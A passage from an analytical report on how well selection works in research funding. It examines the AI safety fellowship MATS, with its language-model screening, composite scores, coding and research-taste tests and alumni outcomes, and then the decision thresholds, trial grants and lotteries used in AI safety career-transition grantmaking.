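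Funders that expect too many applications can also limit how many each university submits. Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that this moves part of the selection into universities. According to an earlier review commissioned by UKRI, universities may be less experienced at selection. The funder would also have no record of researchers whom their own university turned away, so false negatives would be even harder to count.

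The last of the new methods is AI-assisted assessment, which UKRI will first test on past applications by comparing an AI's conclusions with the panels' decisions. But panels are an inconsistent standard. At the level of agreement found in the NSF experiment, a second panel that could fund one proposal in five would pick only about half of the first panel's winners. An AI that picked half of UKRI's past winners would therefore agree with the panels about as well as another panel would. To find out whether the AI chose better or worse, UKRI would have to compare its scores with what the researchers went on to produce, including those who weren't funded.

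## MATS: selecting research fellows in AI safety

MATS is a nonprofit that trains researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI. Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project under mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. MATS now runs three cohorts a year and gives each fellow housing, meals, a $5,000 monthly stipend and a computing budget. Like EMBO, it chooses people more than projects. But its mentors rate the fellows' work, so MATS can check its choices within months instead of waiting years for citations.

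### An unsigned analysis

Most of the evidence on how well MATS selects fellows comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026. The analyses are unsigned and are not on MATS's main website, but they use anonymised applications and mentors' evaluations that only MATS would hold. One of them, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, credits some of the work to a colleague by first name, and MATS's staff list includes someone with that name who runs the application process.

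This is almost certainly MATS's own internal study. Its figures are somewhat trustworthy, but its conclusions are less so. It reads like working notes, and an AI probably helped produce it, since it refers to an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The text contradicts the tables in several places, and the tables are probably more reliable.

### How MATS chose the summer 2026 cohort

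In earlier cohorts, mentors mostly reviewed their own applicants. For summer 2026, its tenth cohort, MATS reviewed everyone centrally for the first time, in three stages:

1. About 2,200 people applied. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.
2. A language model graded the rest against a rubric, and MATS sent about 600 of them on to mentors.
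3. Applicants chose which mentors to apply to, and the mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

Three-quarters of the applicants chose the empirical track, which runs experiments on AI systems. For them, the rubric produced a composite score from 0 to 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

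Technical execution combines machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). The rubric multiplies the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it is in a distant one. A research skills score of 3 therefore falls to 1.8 if the applicant's experience is in a distant area.

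### Who the mentors wanted

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite score predicted which empirical-track applicants at least one mentor would rank, with an AUC of 0.82. That figure is inflated because MATS used the same score to decide which applicants the mentors would see, and mentors could rank only those. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 in the model of noisy review.

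MATS also filtered less strictly than it had planned. Of the 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, 791 reached the mentors, including many with low scores. The table divides all 1,683 into fifths by composite score, with counts calculated from MATS's percentages.

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached mentors | Ranked by a mentor | Share ranked, of those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
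| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Third | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Top fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

The composite score clearly works as a filter, though an imperfect one. Mentors saw 260 applicants from the bottom three-fifths and ranked 22 of them. If mentors had also seen the 892 applicants the filter rejected, and had ranked them at the same rate as others with similar scores, they would have ranked about 79. Judged by mentors' opinions, then, roughly 9% of the rejected applicants were false negatives. This estimate is probably too high, since mentors have few places and MATS often had a reason for advancing someone with a low score.

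MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that MATS advanced 14 people for their high coding scores, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. MATS also added 118 lower-scoring applicants to the pool, and mentors ranked 11% of them. These groups are small, but comparing them is an easy way to check a filter, and few funders have tried it.

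The analysis recommends a stricter cutoff, at the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach the mentors, to save the mentors' time "without dropping anyone who had a real chance". Its own table, in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, contradicts this. Mentors ranked 19% of the bottom tenth, 7% of the next tenth, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table, about a quarter. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such an uneven pattern. MATS shouldn't base a cutoff on it, because the percentiles may be wrong or applicants from the special routes may have clustered in some of the tenths.

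In the upper half of the same table, which covers roughly the top sixth of the track's applicants, the share ranked rises fairly steadily from 16% to 38%. The composite score therefore still helped predict which of MATS's strongest applicants mentors would prefer.

Mentors' rankings are opinions, though, and the score may have influenced them, because some mentors may have seen it. Mentors who study the inner workings of AI models put most weight on mathematics and research skills, while those who work on controlling AI systems prefer software engineering and soft skills. A single ranking of all applicants can't suit both groups, however accurately MATS measures each skill.

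### From application to performance

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. The summer 2026 cohort had no ratings yet. Mentors rated each fellow's research execution, skill in the subject, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals, and MATS averaged the four ratings.

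The analysis reports that application features explain less than 25% of the variance in these ratings, but its own figures are higher than that in two of the three cohorts. A regression with many features and few people will explain some variance by chance, so the table gives figures corrected for this, using the number of features that MATS lists.

| Cohort | Fellows | Features | Variance explained | Expected from random features | Corrected estimate |
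|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | none |
| Eighth | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| Ninth | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

After the correction, "less than a quarter" is about right. MATS concludes that a rubric can at best identify people unlikely to succeed and that "fine-grained ranking within the top quintile is largely guesswork".

These data don't support either half of that conclusion very well. MATS admitted nobody from the bottom, so it has no ratings to show that it can identify the weakest applicants. The only evidence for that half is the mentors' rankings.

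The claim about the top fifth is also doubtful, because the regressions already test prediction within a group near the top. Every fellow with a rating had already won a place, and in the ninth cohort only about one in eleven completed applications led to a place. The corrected estimates for the eighth and ninth cohorts correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.34, which show a modest ability to predict, though better than guesswork. The correlation between percentiles and citations for NIH's best-scored grants was 0.09.

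Range restriction also affects these correlations. If MATS had chosen the top tenth strictly by these features, a correlation of 0.34 among fellows would imply about 0.66 among all applicants. MATS didn't choose that way, so 0.66 is only a rough guide.

Noise in the ratings also makes the features look less predictive than they are. If one mentor's rating were as unreliable as one NIH reviewer's score, no application could explain more than 34% of the variance in ratings. Mentors work with a fellow for weeks, so their ratings are probably more reliable than that, but MATS hasn't measured their reliability. Mentors seem to form one overall impression of each fellow, since a single factor accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation across the four ratings.

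A bias in the other direction is possible, because mentors had picked these fellows themselves, and one who was impressed by an applicant's publications may later rate that person generously. An outcome that mentors don't judge would avoid this problem, but the available ones are poor. Reviewers score each fellow's research plan, but MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these scores correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts) and almost not at all with later publications. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting who would publish. For the eighth cohort, however, the model was fitted to only 21 people, and with so many features even random ones would have produced a high AUC.

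### Language models against human reviewers

For the eighth and ninth cohorts, MATS could compare human grading with a simple form of the language-model grading. Human reviewers had scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Later, a language model classified each item of experience on the same applicants' CVs as "familiar", "applied" or "expert", and MATS counted the items in each group.

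The human scores explained 16% and 18% of the variance in mentors' ratings in the two cohorts, and the language model's counts explained 5% and 6%. After correction for chance, the figures are about 12% for the human scores in both cohorts and 1% for the language model's counts. According to the analysis, this comparison is unfair to the 2026 rubric, which turns the same evidence into much richer scores. MATS had not applied the full rubric to the older applications, so as of May 2026 nobody knew whether the score used to choose the 600 predicts how well fellows perform.

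The closest substitute was a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose fellows for the group they mentor jointly. Among the 87 applicants who completed it, the composite score correlated with test results at only 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, and the test measures engineering more than research. Even so, the correlation is disappointing for a score that gives technical execution a weight of 35%.

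The language model also advised on which mentors each applicant might suit, and here it was useful only for filtering. Mentors almost never ranked the people it had advised against, but they ranked only about 3% of those it recommended. (Each mentor ranks very few people, so most advice to reject someone would turn out to be right anyway.)

MATS had seen no sign that central review improved its cohorts. The analysis describes mentors' ratings as stable over four cohorts, with 25% to 35% of fellows scoring at least 8 out of 10. But MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives a figure of 40% for the ninth cohort, the first with some central review. That cohort also had the highest average rating of the four. The difference is small, and mentors may have rated the ninth cohort more generously.

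### The coding test

MATS used to give many applicants a commercial coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that scores predicted who would get in, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but did not predict mentors' ratings of those admitted. The correlations with ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts, averaging about −0.09 with a margin of error of about 0.14. The analysis calls this contrast a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

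This is less of a paradox than it looks, because selection can hide a real benefit from coding skill. Fellows with poor coding scores must usually have had other strengths to get in. Suppose that among all applicants, coding has a correlation of 0.2 with performance and everything else MATS considers has a correlation of 0.3. If MATS admits the top tenth and gives coding about the weight those AUCs imply, the correlation between coding and performance among its fellows falls to about 0.07.

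Even 0.07 is slightly above what the three cohorts' results suggest, so coding probably matters less than MATS had assumed. The results are a good reason not to choose between two strong applicants by their coding scores, but a weaker reason to stop using the test to screen out people who can't code, since MATS has no ratings for people it rejected.

MATS has kept a coding assessment in its empirical track. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, all applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test with the first application. Those who pass the first stage take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before they choose mentors. The coding assessment takes three to five hours.

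### The research-taste test

Research taste is the ability to judge which research is worth doing. In the 2026 test, applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction, and graders gave each applicant one of four grades or flagged them for cheating with AI. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the test.

Mentors ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who came near and 12% of those who fell below. The test's AUC was 0.63, about the same as the composite score's 0.62 in the same group. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so they seem to measure different things. Adding the first part of the test to the composite score raised the AUC by 0.05, though the confidence interval just includes zero. This gain gets little emphasis in the analysis, but it is about as much as two equally good,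 independent measures should add to each other.

The more serious doubt is whether the test measures research ability at all. Mentors had asked for the test and apparently saw the results, so they may have based their rankings partly on the grades. Nobody had yet compared the grades with how fellows performed.

The 24 applicants whom graders flagged for cheating scored 64 on average, as high as the top grade, so an applicant who cheated without being caught would have looked like one of the best. Mentors ranked only three of the 24, probably because they knew about the flag.

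### What alumni do next

On its application page for the January 2027 cohort, MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. A few months earlier, it reported 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025. MATS gives no response rate for either figure, but it may not have surveyed alumni, since its staff said in 2024 that they were looking up where each former fellow worked.

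In the 2024 survey, 72 alumni of MATS's first four programmes replied, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of them were working on AI alignment, either in a job or internship or independently. The share among all alumni of those programmes would be about 36% if no non-respondents were doing so and about 90% if all of them were. A survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents. MATS gives no response rate for it, but counted 446 fellows a few months later, which suggests that roughly 28% replied. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to answer.

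If the 75% figure is right, and success means working in the field, about 25% of the fellows MATS selected were false positives. That is low for such a selective programme, although some fellows would have entered the field without MATS, and the programme helped others get jobs.

Figures about alumni can't give a false-negative rate, because they leave out everyone MATS rejected. In summer 2026, about 2,080 applicants got no offer. If a tenth of them go on to do good work in AI safety anyway, they will outnumber the fellows, but the 75% figure for alumni will be the same whether or not any of them do.

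### The people MATS turned away

When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Ryan Kidd, who runs the program, wrote in an online comment that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 5% of applicants.

About 26% of the 2026 applicants said they had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. Returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly because more of them got as far as the mentors. But this group includes only people who chose to reapply, and the form had no question about which cohort had rejected them or how close they had come to getting in.

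*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of 17 programmes, found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group, and that only two reported a response rate for their surveys.

Yale EA, a student group that runs a much smaller fellowship on effective altruism, found no link in two years of data between its fellows' interview scores and how involved they later became. It didn't track the people it had rejected, because it expected them to be less involved whatever their merits. The next autumn it admitted everyone it interviewed. This is close to the test that Lindner and Nakamura wanted from NIH, in a setting where a mistaken admission does very little harm.

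MATS could compare people who received offers with people on the waiting list to help show what the fellowship achieves, without admitting anyone extra. With one cohort, this comparison would reliably detect only a gap of about 19 percentage points or more in the share who end up working in AI safety. Three cohorts would lower that minimum to about 11 points.

To test its selection, MATS could look up the 892 empirical-track applicants who never reached a mentor in 2026 and check whether those with higher composite scores were more likely to be working in AI safety a few years later. It already has their scores, and the group is probably large enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.1.

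## Career-transition grants in AI safety

A career-transition grant pays a person to study or work full-time for some months to move into a new field. MATS can ask mentors how its fellows did, but a funder that pays someone to retrain on their own has to find out for itself whether that person ended up in the field. Funders in AI safety have published very little about these outcomes, so it is easier to describe how they choose applicants and work out how accurate they need to be than to say how accurate they are.

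### How the funders choose

When the Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, to projects of all kinds as well as to people changing careers. One manager examined each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold.

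Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. It accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those it didn't reject at first sight. So it rejected about a quarter of applications at first sight and half of the rest after closer review.

The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. When funding fell at the end of 2022, the managers raised the threshold to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. They later put on hold roughly the lowest-scored 40% of the grants that still passed, so the fund was effectively ranking grants instead of just filtering them.

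The fund announced its closure in August 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other funders now make many such grants, that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that unusual grants, including some to individuals, created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. Most of the managers had spent the bulk of their time doing the kind of work they were funding. EA Funds retired the name because it thinks the fund's record mostly reflects those managers' judgement, which a new team wouldn't inherit.

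Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and is starting with about $1 million. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and can pay for training, though the fund is mainly meant to get new projects started. The team expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to justify the rest.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, comes closest to a pure filter. According to its *Career development and transition funding*, it has no minimum or maximum number of grants and intends to fund every application above its general bar. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a CV, a budget and any university transcripts, and some have a short interview. It recommended $6.7 million for these grants from 2022 to 2024.

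BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, also funds career transitions. Its *Career Transition Grants* lists 84 awards worth $5.3 million as of November 2026, or about $63,000 each. Applicants must show that they have already started moving into AI safety or biosecurity, preferably through recent work that BlueDot can review. Staff may then ask a follow-up question, consult an expert or contact a referee, and they interview selected applicants. Grantees send weekly updates and have regular check-ins to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan.

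BlueDot also makes much smaller awards, called "rapid grants". BlueDot's *Grants* reports 1,359 of them, totaling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* describes a 15-minute application and a decision in about five days.

Lightcone Commons, a platform shared by several donors, used rankings to decide its first round of grants. Each evaluator ranks projects by priority, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each one. When donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to give a researcher $60,000, the first pays $45,000 and the second $15,000. EA Funds expected the first round to pay out $15 million to $25 million, and forwarded nearly all the Long-Term Future Fund applications that applicants had agreed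 to share.

The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, so one sceptic's low score could get an application rejected, whereas on Lightcone Commons one enthusiastic evaluator may be enough if a donor trusts them, a bit like a golden ticket. Wang's study of rejected conference papers gives some reason to doubt that lone enthusiasts find better work, but those reviewers saw only the paper, and an evaluator in a field as small as AI safety may have worked with the applicant.

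### What became of 23 early grants

The only public figures on how often these grants succeed come from a small 2021 study by Sempere, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He reviewed 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, leaving out five because of possible conflicts of interest. He searched briefly online for each grantee and judged the results against what he thought the fund could have expected.

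| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

If success means meeting or beating expectations, 11 grants succeeded, six fell short, and six have unknown outcomes. The false-positive rate is 26% if all six unknown grants succeeded and 52% if they all failed. Weighted by grant size, the range widens to between 24% and 59%, because the unknown grants were larger than average.

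Sempere's text gives a success rate of 30 to 40%, although 11 out of 23 is 48%. He may have meant the share of money, since successful grants received about 40% of it. Because there were so few grants, allowing for chance widens the range for the false-positive rate to roughly 13% to 71%.

The unknown grants probably weren't all failures. Sempere at first took a missing online record as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of these grantees, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

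Whether a grant met expectations also doesn't show how much it achieved or whether it was worth the money. One of the clearest successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views each before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. But Sempere points out that the grant's value depends on whether those videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which is much harder to measure.

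These were grants of every kind, including one for a community centre in Moscow, so the rate for people changing career could be quite different. In 2023 the fund's managers said they were evaluating their study grants and expected to publish the results. Based on informal checks, they thought these grants were often useful, but no evaluation seems to have appeared before the fund closed.

Coefficient Giving profiles four people it funded, all of whom went on to relevant work or research. One, a former software engineer, now tests AI models at the UK's AI Security Institute. These profiles help show what success looks like, but even a funder whose grants failed 90% of the time could easily find four such cases.

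Sempere noticed that people with experience in the work they proposed seemed to do much better. If that is right, BlueDot is sensible to ask for recent work. But he gives no figures, and if he had split his 23 grants into two equal groups, he could have reliably detected only a gap of at least about 50 percentage points. He also sees a drawback in expecting people to prove themselves through unpaid work before they get funding. Many good applicants can't afford to do that, and transition grants are supposed to help with this problem.

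### The people they turned down

Nobody knows the false-negative rate for any of these programmes, because no funder has published a follow-up of its rejected applicants. The acceptance rates imply that the Long-Term Future Fund turned down about 550 applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Someone could learn a lot by searching online for a random 100 of those applicants, as Sempere did for grantees. If ten of them now worked in AI safety, the estimated share would be 10%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

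A simple follow-up of rejected applicants would count only people who succeeded without this funder's help. Some of them may have received the same money from another funder, in which case the first funder's mistake did little harm. Coefficient Giving says it may turn down promising applicants who have found equivalent support elsewhere. If those applicants do well, the follow-up would count their rejections as errors of judgement, even though the funder may have judged them correctly.

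Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. During his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because staff had no time to evaluate them properly. He gives no count of these proposals, and he was arguing that more people should become grantmakers. But if he is right, some rejections don't reflect a judgement of the applicant, and a better scoring method wouldn't prevent them. A funder could prevent some by drawing lots among the plausible applications it has no time to read closely, rather than rejecting them all.

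### Judging without a rubric

The former head of an AI policy group argued in 2025 that these funders choose too informally. Both Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund had turned his group down. He had previously run government grant competitions for homelessness services, in which a panel awarded points for specific, published criteria. He argued that the AI safety funders mostly trusted their staff's impressions, and that their rejection letters contained no scores or benchmarks. He thought this let them favour familiar kinds of work without noticing, for example research over political advocacy, and left applicants guessing what to aim for.

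Grantmakers gave him several answers. One was that the Long-Term Future Fund deliberately chose managers with different principles, so common criteria would defeat the purpose. Another was that cost-effectiveness estimates in this field are too unreliable to be much better than a qualitative guess. A third was that applicants would do whatever earned points, for example by arranging pointless meetings with officials. He replied that a rubric can also score the quality of the meetings, and that a funder can overrule the score as long as it writes down why.

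His complaint concerned grants to organisations, and it applies less well to transition grants. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot both publish what they look for in applicants, though without points or weights. There is little evidence that points would help them choose better people. Even NIH's detailed scoring only weakly predicts the output of funded projects. Applicants, many of whom now write with AI tools, could also use a published rubric to work out exactly what to put in a 250-word statement.

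The worry that grantmakers will favour people they know is harder to dismiss. When EA Funds announced how it would distribute the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, one reader replied that in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers. A rubric wouldn't necessarily prevent favouritism, since the same people would award the points, but it might make favouritism easier for others to spot.

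The best reason to write judgements down is that a funder can check them later. The judgements need to be specific forecasts, such as "30% chance of working full-time in AI safety two years from now", because a label like "strong applicant" can't be proved wrong. If a funder recorded such a forecast for every applicant, including those it rejected, it could eventually learn whether applicants given a 30% chance succeed more often than those given 10%. Somebody could run a rougher version of this test on the Long-Term Future Fund's old scores by looking up what happened to the applicants.

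At the launch of the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds announced that the fund plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why, including some assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. That is more than most funders do, though EA Funds didn't mention rejected applicants in the plan.

### How sure does a funder need to be?

A funder doesn't need to be very good at predicting success if successes are worth far more than grants cost. Suppose a grant costs C, and a person who succeeds will do work that the funder values at V. The grant is worth making if p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance of success, so the minimum chance is

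p = C / V.

If the grant costs $60,000 and a success is worth $1 million, the funder should fund anyone with more than a 6% chance. (The $1 million is only an illustration. Nobody has a good estimate of what one more person working on AI safety is worth.)

In this example, funding someone who fails wastes $60,000, while rejecting someone who would have succeeded loses $940,000, so one false negative is as bad as nearly 16 false positives. A funder in this position should fund everyone except those whose chances of success are below 6%, so it only needs to identify those people and doesn't need to rank applicants.

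A success rate of about half, like the one Sempere found, therefore doesn't show whether a funder's bar is set correctly, because it averages over all grantees and the bar should be judged by the weakest ones. If the grantees who only just got in succeed 20% of the time, and the threshold should be 6%, the funder is too strict and is rejecting people it should fund. If the bar were set correctly, about 94% of borderline grantees would fail.

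A few people may also produce most of the value. A 1% chance of something worth $10 million is worth $100,000, more than the cost of a $60,000 grant. But a funder that made 84 such grants, as many as BlueDot has made, would have a 43% chance of seeing no successes. EA Funds may be right to expect most of its grants to return little, but if so, it is very hard to tell a good portfolio of long shots from a bad one.

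Strictly, p should be the amount by which the grant raises the person's chance of success. If their chance is 30% with the grant and 20% without it, the grant adds 10 percentage points and is worth making. If their chance without it is 27%, the grant adds only 3 points and isn't worth making, even though this applicant looks better on paper.

Some grants mainly make a career change happen sooner. Bryce Cai, whom Coefficient Giving profiles, estimates that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without the money. If a success is worth $1 million spread evenly over ten years, getting it four months earlier is worth about $33,000, so a $60,000 grant isn't worth making even if success is certain. If nearly all the value comes in the next three years, as people who expect very rapid progress in AI might think, the same four months are worth about $111,000, and the grant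 is worth making if the chance of success is at least 54%.

If a funder could recognise every failing grant halfway through and stop paying, a failure would cost $30,000 instead of $60,000, and the minimum chance would fall from 6% to about 3%. BlueDot's check-ins could help identify failing grants early.

### What failure costs the grantee

So far this counts only the funder's money, but a failed transition also harms the grantee. BlueDot's transition grants require a full-time commitment and don't allow even a part-time job alongside, so many grantees will have to quit their jobs.

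The Long-Term Future Fund often offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry. At that rate, someone who could earn $10,000 a month gets $7,000, so a $60,000 grant lasts between eight and nine months and costs them about $26,000 in lost pay. If they fail and need three months to find another job, they lose another $30,000. Adding these losses to the funder's costs raises the minimum chance of success needed to justify the grant from 6% to about 11%.

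The adjustment would be larger for people who struggle to return to their old profession or who have a family to support. It doesn't include disappointment, which may be considerable for someone who has reorganised their life in the hope of doing important work.

Applicants choose to apply and know some of the risks, but many will take an award as a sign that experts expect them to succeed. A funder that makes grants at a 10% chance of success should tell applicants so before they quit their jobs. Sempere kept most of his assessments private because a public verdict of failure could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk.

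### When money, mentors or jobs are scarce

The 6% threshold assumes that funding one person doesn't prevent anything else the funder values. This table shows how the minimum chance for a $60,000 grant changes when it does. The last three rows leave out the grantee's own losses.

| Situation | Minimum chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing is scarce | 6% |
| Nothing is scarce, counting the grantee's lost pay | 11% |
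| Money is scarce, and other grants return $5 per dollar | 30% |
| Mentors are scarce, and the grantee displaces someone with a 25% chance | 25% |
| Jobs are scarce, and the grantee is worth $150,000 more than whoever would otherwise get the job | 40% |

If money is scarce, a failed grant costs whatever the funder could have achieved by spending the money elsewhere. If other spending produces $5 of value per dollar, each $60,000 grant uses money that could have produced $300,000 of value. A false positive then costs $300,000 and a false negative $700,000, only a little more than twice as much. Ranking starts to matter because the funder wants the applicants most likely to succeed, not everyone with a reasonable chance.

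The amount of funding available may change quickly. EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended charitable giving. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost most of their value within two years, and suspects that the field's biggest donors hold much of their wealth in AI. One commenter asked Claude for the probability of such a crash and got 10%, which they thought was too low if anything. A funder that keeps its applicants' scores will at least know which grants to drop first if it suddenly has to raise its bar.

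If every grantee needs a mentor and there aren't enough mentors, the funder should compare each applicant with the person they would displace. Even if a funder can afford to support a hundred people who each have a 6% chance of success, it should try to choose the best twenty if only twenty can get mentors. MATS faces this problem, which is why it asks mentors to rank applicants.

A shortage of jobs lowers the value of a successful grant. If a grantee gets a job that somebody nearly as good would otherwise have filled, the field gains only the difference between them. If that difference is worth less than $60,000, the grant isn't worth making, even if the funder is certain the person will be hired. The usual measure of success, whether grantees found jobs in the field, wouldn't capture this, because every grantee could find a job while the field gained almost nothing.

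EA Funds argues that the field already has many courses and fellowships to train people but too few organisations to employ them, and it designed the Transformative AI Fund partly to help start more organisations. If EA Funds is right, the threshold for an ordinary transition grant should be much higher than 6%, and the best applicants may be those who would start an organisation or work independently.

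### A small grant before the large one

A funder that can't tell who will succeed could pay people to try the work for a few weeks first. Suppose 100 people apply, 30 of them would succeed with a full grant, and the funder has $2.52 million, enough for 40 grants of $63,000. If it chooses 40 applicants at random, it can expect 12 successes.

Now suppose it first gives all 100 people $3,000 for a trial project. That costs $300,000 and leaves enough for 35 full grants. To get 12 successes from 35 grants, the funder needs 34% of them to succeed, compared with 30% under the lottery. In general, the trial pays for itself if the success share rises above

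b / (1 − n·t / B),

where b is the share of applicants who would succeed, n is the number of people in the trial, t is what the trial costs per person and B is the whole budget. Here that is 0.30 / (1 − 300,000 / 2,520,000), or 34%.

That isn't a demanding standard. The next table uses the model of noisy review to estimate what the funder would get if it gave full grants to the 35 people who did best in the trial.

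| Method | Full grants | Share that succeed | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no trial | 40 | 30% | 12.0 |
| Trial with a correlation of 0.1 with success | 35 | 34% | 11.8 |
| Trial with a correlation of 0.2 | 35 | 38% | 13.1 |
| Trial with a correlation of 0.5 | 35 | 50% | 17.5 |

The trial breaks even at a correlation of about 0.12, which is lower than most of the estimates of reviewers' skill in earlier sections.

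However, a lottery among all applicants is easy to beat. A funder whose application scores have a correlation of 0.2 with success would expect nearly 15 successes from its best 40 applicants without a trial. To match that with 35 grants, the trial and the application together would need a correlation of about 0.3. If they measure completely different things, the trial would need about 0.25 by itself. That seems achievable, since a few weeks of real work should reveal more than a personal statement, but nobody has published a test of it for these grants.

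A trial for everyone is a bad idea if there is money for only a few grants. With a budget of $630,000, enough for ten grants, trials for all 100 people would use up nearly half the money. The funder could then make only about five grants, and 57% of them would have to succeed to match the lottery. It would do better to use applications to choose 25 people for the trial. This brings the break-even share back to 34% if the shortlisted people are no better than the rest, and the funder would reach that share more easily if they are better.

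This arithmetic leaves out other benefits of trials. People can often do a small project in the evenings or during a holiday, so they find out whether they like the work before giving up a salary. Some may discover that they don't want the larger grant, which saves the funder from a mistake that no reviewer could have predicted. The main drawback is delay. If a success is worth $1 million over three years, delaying 12 successful people by a month costs about $330,000, or a third of the value of one success.

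BlueDot already makes grants of about the right size for a test, though it didn't set them up as one. Its rapid grants average roughly a twentieth of its transition grants, and people can ask for one simply to explore a new direction. BlueDot reports that most of the first 77, which totaled just over $50,000, paid for computing. It later came to treat the grants as small bets on talented people. With 1,359 on record, it could check whether the people who did good work with a few thousand dollars went on to do well with more. An AI could now do much of a short research project, so the funder would also have to talk to people about what they did and why.

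### How many people it takes to find out

To learn whether a grant raises people's chances, a funder could draw lots among applicants it can't separate and then compare the winners with the losers. Suppose 30% of people succeed with the grant and 10% without it. The number needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 30% and 10%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.09) / 0.04, or about 60 people per group. The same calculation applies to a test of selection, such as comparing grantees with high scores and grantees with low ones.

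Sixty grants at BlueDot's average size cost about $3.8 million, which is most of what it has spent on transition grants so far. The money would still go to plausible applicants, but the funder would lose any benefit of choosing among them and would have to keep in touch with the 60 who got nothing. Funders could also share the work. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving began several weeks of evaluating its applicants jointly with BlueDot, and a lottery across both programmes would reach 60 grants much sooner than either would alone.

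Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. Distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 20% takes about 290 people in each group. Distinguishing 30% from 24%, which is roughly the smallest improvement that would justify a $60,000 grant in the earlier example, takes about 860 in each group. The Long-Term Future Fund made slightly fewer than 860 grants of all kinds in nine years. A funder can therefore find out whether its transition grants work very well, but probably not whether they are only just worth the money.
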